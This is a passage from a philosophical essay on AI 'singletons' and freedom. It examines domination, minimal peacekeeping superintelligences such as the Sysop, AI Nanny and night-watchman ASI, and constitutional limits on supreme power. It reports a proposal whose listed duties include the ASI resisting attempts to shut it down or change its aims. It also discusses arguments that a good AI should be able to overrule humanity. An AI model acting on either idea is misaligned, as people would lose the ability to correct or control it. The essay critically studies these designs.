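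Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, thinks the deeper complaint is about being another person's inferior. As Pettit explains this view, one person is subordinate to another only if the difference in power registers with them in some way, and only individual human beings can be anyone's superior in the relevant sense. On this view, a hidden machine could not subordinate anyone, but the idle emperor could. Pettit replies that people at the mercy of a master object mainly to his power over them, and only secondarily to their lower rank. His reply seems stronger for singletons, because people who learned that a machine could take their homes at will would find little comfort in the fact that it did not outrank them.

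A machine with fixed goals is a harder case than the emperor, since its will may never change. Republicans disagree about what makes power "arbitrary", their word for uncontrolled. Some say power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows about. A machine with fixed, public goals might pass this test. Others, including Pettit, say the people affected must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob may refuse her pleas tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. The guardian machine, by contrast, locks the cupboard on its own judgment that she drinks too much.

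### Whether anyone could be free under a singleton

Pettit thinks a state can govern without dominating its citizens. In his view, a right to leave can stop it from keeping them in its territory against their will, the rule of law can stop it from treating like cases differently, and elections combined with opportunities to challenge decisions can stop it from choosing whatever general laws it wants. How such rules could bind a supreme power is a question for constitutional design, but a right to leave would be of little use under a world singleton. Pettit says that people have to live under some state or other because of historical necessity, not because of any one state's power. Under a singleton, having to do so would be a sign of its power, because it could prevent any alternative from arising.

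Under his test, citizens have enough control if those who lose from a decision have good reason to think it was just "tough luck". Suppose the disarmament federation closes a factory that is a town's main employer. If it applied a published rule and the town could appeal, the workers might be angry but would have no reason to suspect malice. If the idle emperor closed the factory, they might reasonably wonder whether he did it because they had offended him.

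Kolodny objects that any body strong enough to check the state would itself dominate individuals. Pettit answers that people can have a joint plan for one purpose without having one for another. Drivers who follow the rules of the road act together to avoid collisions, but that gives them no joint plan to attack cyclists. Similarly, voters may be able to remove a government without being able to gang up on a neighbour. Pettit's answer holds only while voters have no joint plan against other people, and the free citizens of the caste republic already have one against the slaves.

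### Freedom as the absence of interference

On Berlin's account of "negative" liberty, by contrast, a person is free to the extent that others do not obstruct what they could otherwise do. The idle emperor obstructs almost nothing, so his subjects are very free in this sense, and freer than they would be under an elected world government that banned alcohol and set a curfew.

Republicans find this hard to accept. They imagine a colony that an empire has neglected for years. The colonists win independence and elect a government that passes more laws than the empire did, so on the negative view they have become less free. Berlin could reply that the colonists have gained something else. He thought the wish to govern oneself might be as deep as the wish for a free area of action, but that it was "not a desire for the same thing".

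A totalizing singleton under strict rules poses the opposite problem for republicans. If known and fairly applied laws regulated every detail of life, people would have a great deal of freedom from arbitrary power but hardly any choice. Few would want to live that way, so non-interference must have some value of its own.

Defenders of negative liberty can also explain much of what seems wrong with the kindly master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think a person's freedom depends on the combinations of actions open to her and the probability that others will interfere. A subject of the idle emperor may be able to mock him or keep her house, but perhaps not both. Arbitrary power also makes future interference more likely, other things being equal, even if none has happened yet.

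The risk depends on the period considered. If the emperor's dynasty has a 1 per cent chance of turning cruel each year, someone who lives under it for fifty years has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing this happen, so their freedom is insecure on either account. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, the risk over fifty years is only about half a per cent. Carter and Kramer could then call that person almost entirely free, while Pettit would still say that they have a master. But at the same rate, the dynasty has a 63 per cent chance of turning cruel within ten thousand years. For a singleton that might last that long, even someone who cares only about interference has a strong reason to want any enforceable limits that would lower the risk.

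Republicans have sometimes answered that freedom requires interference to be impossible, not just improbable. This asks too much, since a stranger could always stab you in the street. If they require only that nobody can interfere with impunity, they must explain how many attackers the police have to catch. Critics add that some group of people could always overpower you if they joined forces, so everyone would always be dominated. Pettit and Frank Lovett reply that a group that could form does not dominate anyone until its members know they can act together.

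These puzzles matter less for an unchecked singleton, because it already exists as an agent, knows its own strength and can't be punished by anyone. It is about as clear a case of domination as there could be. According to the encyclopedia, the jury "is still out" on whether domination is a distinct kind of unfreedom or just a reliable cause of interference.

### Whether domination by a good ruler would be bad

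Someone can agree with Pettit that an unchecked singleton would make people less free and still want one. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate humanity, but doubts that this would be so bad. He imagines a future in which people grow decadent and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxuries. They will destroy or subjugate all other sentient life unless their AI can act against their interests and stop them. Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops them is better, even though it dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while leaving a suitable agent able to stop us for the right reasons.

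In support, he argues that if being dominated were reason enough not to want a powerful and good agent to exist, we should also hope that there is no God. He adds that parents dominate their children, yet children would be worse off if nobody could overrule them.

Luck's story shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing that matters. But he stipulates that the AI is right about the aliens. People living under a real singleton would have no such guarantee, and it could overrule everyone even when it was wrong. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

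The comparison with parents also supports limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of republicanism notes that family life can be valuable even if the parents' arbitrary power is not a valuable part of it. Children gained when the law gave them rights against their parents, even though parents kept much of their authority. Similarly, people might want a singleton that could stop a war of extermination, but also want enforceable rules against it using that power to take their homes.

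## Minimal singletons

Many people who would reject a world ruler might accept a singleton that stopped wars and otherwise left everyone alone. Since 2001, writers on superintelligence have described several such machines, which differ in what they would do besides keeping the peace and in when, if ever, they would stop.

| Version | What it would do | What it would leave alone | When it would end |
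|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop (2001) | Block attacks and the abuse of any mind, and divide up the Solar System | How people use what they own | No end stated |
| Subtle enforcer (2006) | Guarantee security or a few other background conditions | Almost all of daily life | No end stated |
| Vanishing rule-setter (2008) | Set better rules for the world | What people do within the rules | When the world no longer needs it |
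| AI Nanny (2011) | Watch the world, block dangerous technology, fight disease and scarcity | What kind of future people choose later | Within 200 years |
| Night-watchman ASI (2025) | Prevent invasions, mass killing and rival superintelligences, with several further duties | Ordinary crime and most politics | When the major powers agree |

### The Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) called his version the Sysop, after the person who runs a shared computer system. He was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most humans are uploads living in small, self-governing computers called polises. Egan's polises leave one another in peace, but Yudkowsky doubted that real ones would.

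Yudkowsky saw trouble whether attack or defence turned out to be stronger. If attack is stronger, a single aggressor can destroy everyone who is not already well defended. If a superintelligence founds each polis, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of no aggressors is 37 per cent with a hundred polises and about 0.004 per cent with a thousand. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defence is stronger, the rulers of one polis, which he called a "hell polis", could create and torture trillions of victims behind walls that no rescuer could break.

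The Sysop would prevent both by running underneath everything else, like a computer's operating system. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail with the equivalent of an "illegal operation" message. They also could not create a mind in order to torment it, even on a home computer. People who wanted to remain biological could stay on Earth, where the Sysop would keep watch, though Yudkowsky hoped it would never get in their way.

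This machine would do more than keep the peace. Yudkowsky imagined it offering each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the Solar System. It might also require anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen enough computing power to live on, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty. These rules may be sensible, but they settle long-standing political disputes over who owns what and who may have children.

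Yudkowsky thought programmers should leave the decision about whether to have a Sysop to a well-designed AI, which would work out the answer from the facts. If no single entity could be trusted with so much power, the AI should set up several independent civilisations instead. The AI would therefore have to judge its own trustworthiness, and everyone else would be subject to its decision.

### Enforcers that fade from view

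In 2006, Bostrom described a singleton that would subtly enforce certain background conditions. It might guarantee security or perform a few other minimal tasks of government, and it might increase the diversity of life within its domain if that served its goals. He did not specify which conditions it would enforce or who would choose them. A singleton that prevented only nuclear war would be very different from one that also enforced every debt, though people might rarely notice either.

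Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when the world no longer needed it. He explained that he was strongly individualistic and his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf.

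But he believed he must not program this picture into an AI. He wanted the AI's values to come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, a procedure he called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this procedure, the AI would be a more active guardian if humanity would want that.

Hanson replied that even a very abstract preference about how to run the world is still somebody's preference. He thought many people would regard an attempt to put such an AI in charge as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky answered that cutting a pie into equal slices is morally better than taking all of it, even if whoever cuts it does so because they personally value fairness. That is a good answer to a charge of selfishness, but Hanson was also predicting how others would react. A government that learns that a private group is about to divide up the world may attack before it finds out whether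 the shares are equal.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI guardian to delay the Singularity, a period in which machines smarter than people would transform the world faster than people could follow. He argued that the world needs a machine to keep watch because nobody can halt technological progress, progress lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and human institutions are too slow to keep watch themselves. He thought engineers could build a guardian of limited intelligence much sooner than an AI they could trust to bring about a good Singularity. He would require the guardian to hand over control within 200 years because he did not want to restrict technology permanently.

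The Nanny's "limited" intelligence would still be as far above ours as ours is above that of apes. It would have worldwide surveillance, a huge force of robots, and access to robot factories and self-driving cars. Besides blocking dangerous technologies, it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death, and shortages of food, water and housing. This goes beyond a minimal singleton, but the Nanny belongs in this group mainly because its builders would intend it to be temporary and to leave the largest decisions about the future to others.

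As safeguards, Goertzel gave the Nanny a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and an instruction to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. The inhibition protects large groups better than small ones, because most of humanity might not object if the Nanny broke up an unpopular sect. Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might also misread the instruction to listen. He replied only "Oops" to the possibility that someone would notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

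A fixed date has the advantage that everybody can tell when it has passed. But if researchers learned how to build a safe successor after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180 to use it. Goertzel suggested relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries if they had still not learned how after 200 years. His article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

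Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, questioned whether a Nanny would be any easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that making one safe would require solving most or all of the same problems. Goertzel thought the hardest of these was keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself to become vastly more intelligent. The Nanny would not rewrite itself in this way, so its builders would avoid that problem. They would still have to give a machine with control of the world goals that matched their intentions, and Goertzel conceded that there was no perfect way to do so.

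### The night watchman

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the "night-watchman state" famous in the 1970s. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, preserves its own monopoly on force, and does little else. In August 2022 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, applied the idea to AI in tweets collected in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*. He wanted a "night watchman Singleton" that would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing more. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would stop the AIs from going to war. But he wrote that there would be no recovering from even a single failure of the watchman.

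Dalrymple suggested that the watchman should judge the world by the citizen whose boundaries are least secure, where a boundary separates a person from their surroundings. If ninety-nine people have a security of 10 and one has a security of 2, the world scores 2. If all hundred have a security of 5, the world scores 5, so the watchman prefers the second world. It would never sacrifice the most vulnerable person to make the rest safer. But if it could do nothing for that person, it would see no value in making anyone else safer.

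It would also protect people only from harms that come from outside their bodies. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that Dalrymple expected this approach could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which grows inside a person's boundary. The post's author thinks that no finite list of prohibitions would keep humanity safe, and that obeying one could even lead to a dystopia. For example, people might willingly hand one decision after another to persuasive machines until they no longer controlled anything, without any machine ever crossing a boundary.

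### A night watchman built by treaty

In 2025 an AI alignment researcher spent a week at Forethought and then published a much more detailed plan, which Forethought has not endorsed. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose job is to maintain world peace. The researcher learned only afterwards that Dalrymple and the engineer Eric Drexler had considered a similar idea under almost the same name.

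The plan is for a world in which the United States, China and perhaps others are racing to build superintelligence and a war between them is possible. In this world, AI is advancing so suddenly that the world will go from humans making most important decisions to superintelligence within a year or two, and researchers have basically learned how to train AIs they can trust.

The author thinks that such a world would be dangerous even with trustworthy AI. If many people had powerful AIs, a small group could use one to make a biological weapon. If only one country did, a rival might start a nuclear war to avoid falling under its control. A leading power or coalition should therefore build the watchman, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. It would have seven duties:

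1. Keep the peace between countries and prevent catastrophes such as genocide or the release of an engineered virus. National governments would still deal with individual murders.
2. Watch the world closely enough to do this, while intruding as little as possible.
3. Prevent anyone from training a rival superintelligence, or inspect the rival to make sure that it would not do anything the watchman would want to stop.
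4. Resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders agreed beforehand.
5. Stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early.
6. Prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as an authoritarian regime that uses AI to entrench itself.
7. Prevent underhanded negotiating tactics, such as extortion.

The watchman would keep improving itself, and might pay for this by earning money in the ordinary economy. As it grew stronger, it could safely permit stronger AIs, so the ban on rivals would not hold AI at one level forever.

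The duty about space rests on an analogy. If England had given the other major powers parts of Canada in 1700 in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth, nobody today would feel bound by the treaty, because the rulers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. The author thinks that a country buying up the galaxy today would be in much the same position as England.

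### A threatened invasion

The author's main example is a Russian invasion of Poland. The watchman could easily see Russia's tanks and troop trains gathering, but it would be harder to tell whether Russia meant to invade. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia described its build-up as exercises. A mistaken warning would do little harm, but destroying an army that really was on exercise would be an act of aggression. The watchman would therefore do best to warn early but wait to use force, perhaps until troops reached the border.

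The watchman would warn Russia that it had seen the preparations and that the invasion would fail. Suppose Russia's leaders value conquering Poland at 10, put the harm they would suffer in a war at 4, and would have a 60 per cent chance of winning if nobody interfered. Invading is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2, compared with 0 for not invading. If the watchman is certain to stop them and destroy weapons worth 3, invading is worth −3, so they don't invade.

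If they think the watchman will stop them with probability *p*, invading is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 2 − 5*p*, so they back down if *p* is more than 40 per cent. If they valued Poland at 20 instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed about 73 per cent. A watchman that has never fought might therefore have to demonstrate its strength before a determined government believed its warning.

If Russia attacked anyway, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. This may be feasible for a parked tank, but it is harder to see how the watchman would disable a submerged submarine without endangering the crew. Russia would then have fewer weapons, and its neighbours might be tempted to take advantage. The watchman would have to guard Russia's borders as firmly as Poland's, so stopping one invasion could make it responsible for defending a great power for years.

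### Three claims for the proposal

The author claims that some version of the watchman would win broad support, protect humanity in the short run, and lock in almost nothing.

To win support for the watchman, the powers would first negotiate a document setting out its duties. They would then observe the training closely enough to be confident that the AI followed this document and was not secretly loyal to one of them. The author would accept about half this much transparency if the powers mostly trusted the process. Such a treaty would also partly answer Hanson's objection, since the strongest governments would have agreed to the AI and would have less reason to treat it as an act of war.

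The author compares the negotiations to those over the United States Constitution, when the states disagreed about representation and the slave trade but compromised because almost any union was better for them than none. The comparison is more troubling than the author suggests, because the compromise on the slave trade prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the people being enslaved had no delegates. The author similarly accepts, with regret, that China might insist on an exception allowing it to invade Taiwan, in which case the negotiating powers would reach agreement by sacrificing Taiwan's security.

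The author expects protecting humanity to be fairly easy, because the watchman would be by far the most capable AI and would keep it that way. This assumes that people can build a trustworthy superintelligence. One commenter wondered why people who could do that shouldn't instead build one to make life as good as possible. A defender of the watchman could reply that governments disagree deeply about what makes life good but share a fear of nuclear war, so they are more likely to agree on the narrower job of protecting humanity.

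The claim about lock-in depends on the watchman having a small role that the powers can revise. The author suggests that a panel of people or AIs could decide unclear cases, somewhat like a court. The watchman could instead predict what such a panel would decide, or work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it should be difficult and require a consensus of the major powers. The rules should not name those powers, because the United States and China may no longer matter much in a hundred years.

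A consensus is hard to reach. If five major powers each independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a change, all five would support it only about a third of the time. Someone would also have to decide which countries counted as major. Military strength has usually been a large part of that decision, but it would matter much less under the watchman.

### Variants

The author offers several variants in case the basic plan proves impractical. In one, separate specialised systems guard against biological threats, guard against unsafe AI, and mediate between governments. In another, modelled on the separation of powers, one system decides what to do, a second checks that the decision is within the watchman's remit, and a third carries it out. Either arrangement could still be a singleton if the parts together formed one supreme agency.

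Other variants would not create a singleton. The United States and China could each build a watchman, with the Chinese one overseeing America and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. If the American watchman tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tried to stop it from interfering, no higher authority could settle the matter. A watchman that relied only on diplomacy would not be a singleton because a determined state could ignore it. If progress is slower and people do not yet fully trust AI, the author suggests a conventional treaty under which countries would gradually build stronger AIs and check one another's training.

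A commenter proposed giving several watchmen completely separate territories and letting people move between them. Someone who found one watchman oppressive could then leave, which they couldn't do if there were only one. But the commenter also welcomed the prospect of some watchmen being lax about new AIs, which raises Yudkowsky's pack-of-cards problem again. If one lax territory produced an aggressor stronger than the watchmen, people in the strict territories would suffer too.

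### Duties beyond keeping the peace

Some of the seven duties have little obvious connection with peace. One commenter called these additions poison pills that would make governments reject the whole plan. The commenter argued that almost all negotiation uses leverage, so a ban on underhanded tactics could cover nearly anything. The commenter also thought a rule about space was unnecessary, because countries ignore absurd claims. For example, the Treaty of Tordesillas divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe between Spain and Portugal in 1494, and the rest of the world took almost no notice.

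The example of Tordesillas helps the author's case. England, France and the Netherlands could ignore the treaty because they had warships. If a country's probes reached a thousand star systems first and the watchman forbade anyone to remove them by force, an absurd claim could become permanent. A watchman that bans force therefore needs some rule about what people may seize before anyone can object. The same argument does not justify the ban on underhanded tactics, which would make the watchman a judge of ordinary diplomacy. The author could drop this ban without weakening the rest of the plan.

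Another commenter would cut the list much further, to rival superintelligences and weapons that can copy themselves, such as engineered viruses. These are the dangers most likely to kill everyone, and deadly viruses are easier to define than aggression. But a singleton this limited could not stop a conventional invasion, even if the losing side might consider using nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan, secession and genocide

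A watchman must know what counts as aggression before it can prevent it. One critic of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asked what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. China would regard this as ordinary policing in one of its provinces, while Taiwan's government would regard it as an invasion. The watchman would be treating Taiwan as a country if it turned the police back, and as a province if it let them through and then disarmed the Taiwanese who resisted. Letting the two sides fight would favour the stronger one.

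The critic also imagined a state that begins to massacre a regional ethnic group, which then tries to secede. Under the plan, the watchman should prevent genocide, so it would presumably stop the killing. It is less clear whether it would then protect the new border or make the survivors live under the government that had tried to kill them. The plan also doesn't specify how many people a government could kill before the watchman stopped treating the deaths as an internal matter.

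The best reply is that all legal systems have unclear cases, and many of these systems still work. The powers could settle the foreseeable disputes in the treaty and leave the rest to the panel. This would make the watchman's behaviour predictable, which matters a lot because a government is less likely to blunder into a war if it knows what the watchman will forbid. But a predictable watchman would not necessarily be neutral. If it resolved the Taiwan dispute through a bargain that weighted each side by its strength, China would get most of what it wanted because it is bigger.

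An AI might apply the rules more impartially than a person. But another commenter observed that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when such judges were available, and doubted that perfectly aligned AIs would necessarily judge better than humans. A third pointed to evidence that training an AI to behave in one way can change its values in unrelated ways, and inferred that training an AI as a watchman would also give it political leanings. Using separate systems to make decisions and to check them would help only if the systems did not all acquire the same leanings.

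### Bargaining without war

Governments rarely fight, but the possibility of fighting affects what they agree to. A state won't accept less in peaceful talks than it expects to gain by fighting, as the political scientists Slantchev and Tarar explain. Kenkel and Schram (2023) note that in standard models of crises, states with private reasons to expect to do well in a war get better outcomes even when the crisis ends peacefully. One commenter on the night-watchman plan concluded that if nobody can go to war, a great deal depends on what replaces war as the last resort.

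Suppose country A holds an oil field worth 100, and country B wants it. Both know that B would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. By fighting, B can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 and A can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Both therefore prefer peace if B gets between 60 and 80 of the field's value. If a watchman forbids war, A can keep the whole field by refusing to negotiate, and B gets nothing when it could otherwise have expected at least 60.

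The watchman would also prevent some fights caused by misjudged odds, because neither side's estimate of its chances would matter. Without one, if A wrongly believed that it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would demand at least 70 while B still demanded at least 60. The field is worth only 100, so they could not both get what they demanded and would fight.

B would foresee its loss and refuse to sign the treaty without compensation. The founders could give B its 60 at the start, but they would then have to settle every important dispute before the watchman existed, whereas the author hoped to leave such questions to a wiser generation. The same overconfidence could also wreck the founding negotiations, because war would still be possible during them.

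The author's best answer is that a war involving superintelligence might be far more destructive. If each side lost 80 instead of 10, A would expect 80 − 80 = 0 from fighting, even with its inflated hopes, and B would expect 70 − 80 = −10. Any division of the field would then be at least as good for both as fighting. Fear of such a war could make agreement much easier, but the founders would still have to choose a division. On Earth they could start from existing property rights, but there are hardly any in space.

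### How light the touch could be

Several commenters doubted that the watchman could be as unobtrusive as its author hopes. One said it would need control over access to space, oversight of AI training, a monopoly on violence, and enough surveillance to prevent surprise attacks. The commenter thought this came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Another could not see how an AI could be in charge of the world and "also really chill".

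Having a power is different from using it, and a minimal singleton that could read everyone's letters might have no reason to. But how much it must monitor depends less on its mandate than on the cheapest weapon that could cause a catastrophe. If only armies could cause one, satellites might be enough. If a few people could make a deadly virus with equipment costing a million dollars, the singleton would have to inspect laboratories. If they could make it in a kitchen, the singleton would have to monitor kitchens, even though its mandate would be the same in all three cases.

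One commenter suggested using AI inspectors to search kitchens for viruses without creating a police state. An AI inspector could report only on viruses, and its operators would then erase its memory of everything else, whereas a human inspector couldn't forget private things he found, such as love letters. A second commenter replied that people would have no reason to believe a promise to do this, and that once they accepted universal searches for one purpose, governments would be tempted to use them for others. The proposal would be much more convincing if outsiders could check what the inspectors recorded, but people would still be relying on nobody ever changing the software.

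### Whether enforced peace is neutral

A minimal singleton can favour some people even if its rules treat everyone alike. It seems neutral because it takes no position on religion, economics or who should govern a particular country. But a referee who ends a football match at half-time also treats both teams the same, and his decision benefits the team that is ahead.

A night watchman that prevented all large-scale fighting from 1900 onward would have stopped both world wars, which killed tens of millions of people, but it would also have protected the European empires from armed rebellion. Algeria became independent in 1962 after more than seven years of war with France. Under the watchman, the Algerians would have had to persuade the French to leave, and France would have had less reason to agree.

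The watchman could instead police only wars between states and ignore rebellions. Algerians could then have fought France, and France could have sent its army against them. But many of the worst wars are civil wars, so a watchman that ignored them would prevent much less war. It could also side with rebels against sufficiently bad governments, as the duty to prevent entrenched authoritarianism seems to require, but it would then be deciding which governments deserve to survive.

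Allowing peaceful change would make the freeze less severe. The watchman could guarantee a right to emigrate, or enforce the results of secession votes. Each guarantee would help people who were on the losing side when the watchman took over, but would also give it another duty and more disputes to judge. A watchman with very few duties would preserve more of the injustices it started with, but it would gradually cease to be minimal if it tried to correct them.

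The hope behind the night-watchman plan is that it would be only a transition. Countries might later choose to form a world government, much as the American states did, and the watchman would allow it as long as nobody used coercion. A short freeze is easier to justify than a long one. But the major powers would all have to agree to retire the watchman, and if country A were one of them, it would have to vote to put its oil field at risk.

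## Singletons limited by a constitution

Suppose a world constitution limits each president to one six-year term, and a president who commands the only heavy weapons on Earth stays in office after her term ends. If nobody can remove her, the limit was unenforceable. If some person or office can remove her, that person or office seems to be the supreme power, and it is unclear who could limit them.

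### Hobbes's regress

Thomas Hobbes thought this problem had no solution. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that anyone who wants to reduce a sovereign's power "must subject himself to the power that can limit it", which must be greater. In a later chapter, he argued that putting laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above him, with power to punish him. That judge is a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish him, and so on without end unless the chain stops at someone whom no law binds.

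A sovereign's own promises don't limit its power, because "he that can bind can release". If the president could cancel the one-term rule by decree, the rule would not bind her even before she cancelled it.

Hobbes also rejected splitting the power. He described a "mixed monarchy" in which an assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army, and laws need the agreement of both and of a third body. He thought such a government was three factions, and compared it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side. England had recently fought a civil war that began after the king and Parliament each claimed command of the militia. Hobbes admitted that people could imagine many evils from unlimited power, but thought perpetual war was much worse.

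In the nineteenth century, the legal theorist John Austin argued that a legally limited sovereign is a contradiction, because law is the sovereign's command and nobody can command himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* points out that the United States is a difficult case for this view, because its constitution limits every branch of government. Austin replied that the American people were the sovereign. H.L.A. Hart, a later legal philosopher, objected that the people would then be commanding themselves.

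The encyclopedia keeps one part of Austin's answer, the distinction between sovereignty (supreme authority) and government (the institutions that exercise it). The people of a world republic could have unlimited authority while their officials had very little. But billions of people cannot all march on the capital, so they would need some organised way to make the president leave office when her term ends.

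### Offices that check one another

Offices can limit one another in a circle. This avoids Hobbes's regress, which depends on the assumption that whoever limits an office must stand above it in everything. In Bostrom's democratic world republic, for example, the president might command the army, while the parliament controlled the army's pay and could dismiss the president. A court might strike down the parliament's laws. The member countries might choose the judges, who could overrule any country that broke world law. Each office could then stop some other office, none would be supreme alone, and the highest agency would be the whole arrangement.

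Bostrom allowed for a singleton limited by a constitution when he wrote that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. A divided government also needs a variety of independent agents, which he thought a singleton could contain. A court full of the president's friends would not limit the president's power, so the judges must care about something else, such as the countries that appointed them or their reputation among lawyers.

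The republic would remain supreme if its president were removed, but it could split into two rival powers if she and the parliament each commanded half the army. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government*, a chapter on Hobbes's argument, argues that a complex system like that of the United States may escape his dilemma if it is "determinately rule-governed", meaning that its rules settle who makes the final decision on each question. England's rules in 1642 did not settle who commanded the militia.

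The chapter adds that the power to enforce a decision must go with the authority to make it. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that President Lincoln had no authority to suspend prisoners' right to have a court review their detention. The army kept the prisoner in the case anyway, and Taney admitted he could not overcome it.

Soldiers may still side with a court against a president, because she has almost no physical strength of her own. Suppose the world army has 100 commanders, and a president who overstays her term will fall if at least 40 refuse her orders. A commander will be shot for refusing while the rest obey, or imprisoned for obeying while the rest refuse, so each wants to do what the others do. If her term ends at noon on 1 January, then on 2 January every commander knows she is a usurper and knows the others know it too, which makes refusing much safer. If the constitution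 let her stay on during an emergency, each commander would have to guess whether the others believed there was one. A clear term limit can hold without anyone above the president to enforce it, which is how a divided government avoids the regress of needing another enforcer above each one.

Many rules cannot be as clear as a date. In 1717 Bishop Benjamin Hoadly told the king that whoever has the final authority to interpret the laws is "truly the Law-giver". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a queen who may not legislate on religion but who orders all shops to close on Sundays and argues that she only wants a common day of rest. Similarly, a federation with power over biological weapons might claim control of every machine that can make DNA.

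According to the encyclopedia, limits can still matter when a government interprets them for itself. New Zealand's courts cannot strike down laws for exceeding constitutional limits, but parliaments of this kind typically respect their limits. However, New Zealand's politicians also know that their voters can move to Australia, while people under a singleton would have nowhere to go outside its authority.

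Hobbes was right that nothing inside the system could limit all the offices and most of the people acting together. If they agreed to enslave a minority, as in the caste republic, the minority would have to look for help abroad. Hobbes also noticed, with disapproval, that limits on kings had often depended on foreign support. The Pope supported Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French supported the barons against King John. Under a singleton there would be no foreign power to provide such help.

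### Federal division of powers

World federalists want to divide power between levels of government as well as between offices. In a federation, the member countries would give certain powers to the centre and keep the rest, whereas the centre of a unitary world state could take back the powers it delegated to its provinces.

Many federalists decide which powers to give the federation by the principle of subsidiarity, under which each decision belongs to the most local level that can handle it. A town would run its own schools. Two countries that share a river would divide the water themselves, and the federation would step in only if they couldn't agree. An engineered virus that could reach every country within weeks would be the federation's responsibility from the start.

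In 1947 more than fifty federalist organisations used the Montreux Declaration to call for a federation of all nations that would handle world affairs, raise its own taxes, control atomic energy and keep its own armed forces. It would also enforce world law directly on individuals. If a minister ordered a secret bomb, the federation could arrest the minister instead of blockading the whole country. The following year, a committee at the University of Chicago published a draft world constitution that gave control of the army to a chamber of guardians, chaired by the president, instead of to the president alone.

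The declaration also required member countries to disarm to the level needed for internal policing. This would prevent wars between them but leave them less able to resist the federation. James Madison answered a similar worry in 1788, when critics feared that the new American government would use its army against the states. He estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 30,000 men, who would face state militias of nearly half a million. World federalists could not give this answer, because their member countries would have disarmed. Those countries could refuse to hand over suspects or urge their own citizens in the world army to disobey, but they would depend on the army's commanders to listen.

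Under subsidiarity, someone must also decide what the lower levels cannot handle, and a federation that decided this for itself could gradually claim authority over almost anything. The European Union lets a third of its national parliaments force a review of a proposed law that they think belongs at the national level. By 2016 they had done this three times, and the European Commission had withdrawn only one of the proposals. A world federation would probably need something stronger, such as a court whose judges the member countries choose.

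### Machines that uphold the rules

Hobbes called laws "artificial chains", which are weak in themselves and hold only because breaking them is dangerous. Machines could also make laws difficult to break. Missiles might be built so that they cannot launch without the court's approval, and robot soldiers so that they stop obeying the president at noon on 1 January.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, could preserve detailed descriptions of values perfectly, and that institutions built from it could competently pursue those values for millions of years. Institutions built to pursue a constitution's values could uphold it far more faithfully than people can. Human judges retire, and their successors read the same words differently. An AI judge would have no family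 for a president to threaten, and it could apply the same reading for centuries, with officials comparing each new copy of it with the original.

But if the president alone could retrain the robot soldiers, she could release herself from any rule they enforced. She would no longer need to win over a majority of 100 commanders, because she could take control of the whole army with one change to the software. The founders could prevent this by requiring the parliament, the court and two thirds of the member countries to approve every change. If nobody could change the software, the machines would have the final authority to interpret the constitution, and would be the lawgiver in Hoadly's sense.

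Faithful enforcement would also make a constitution's mistakes harder to evade. The original United States Constitution required the return of people who escaped slavery by fleeing to another state. In the 1850s some northern juries refused to convict those who had helped them, and many of the fugitives stayed free. Machine police and judges that faithfully upheld the constitution would have returned the fugitives.

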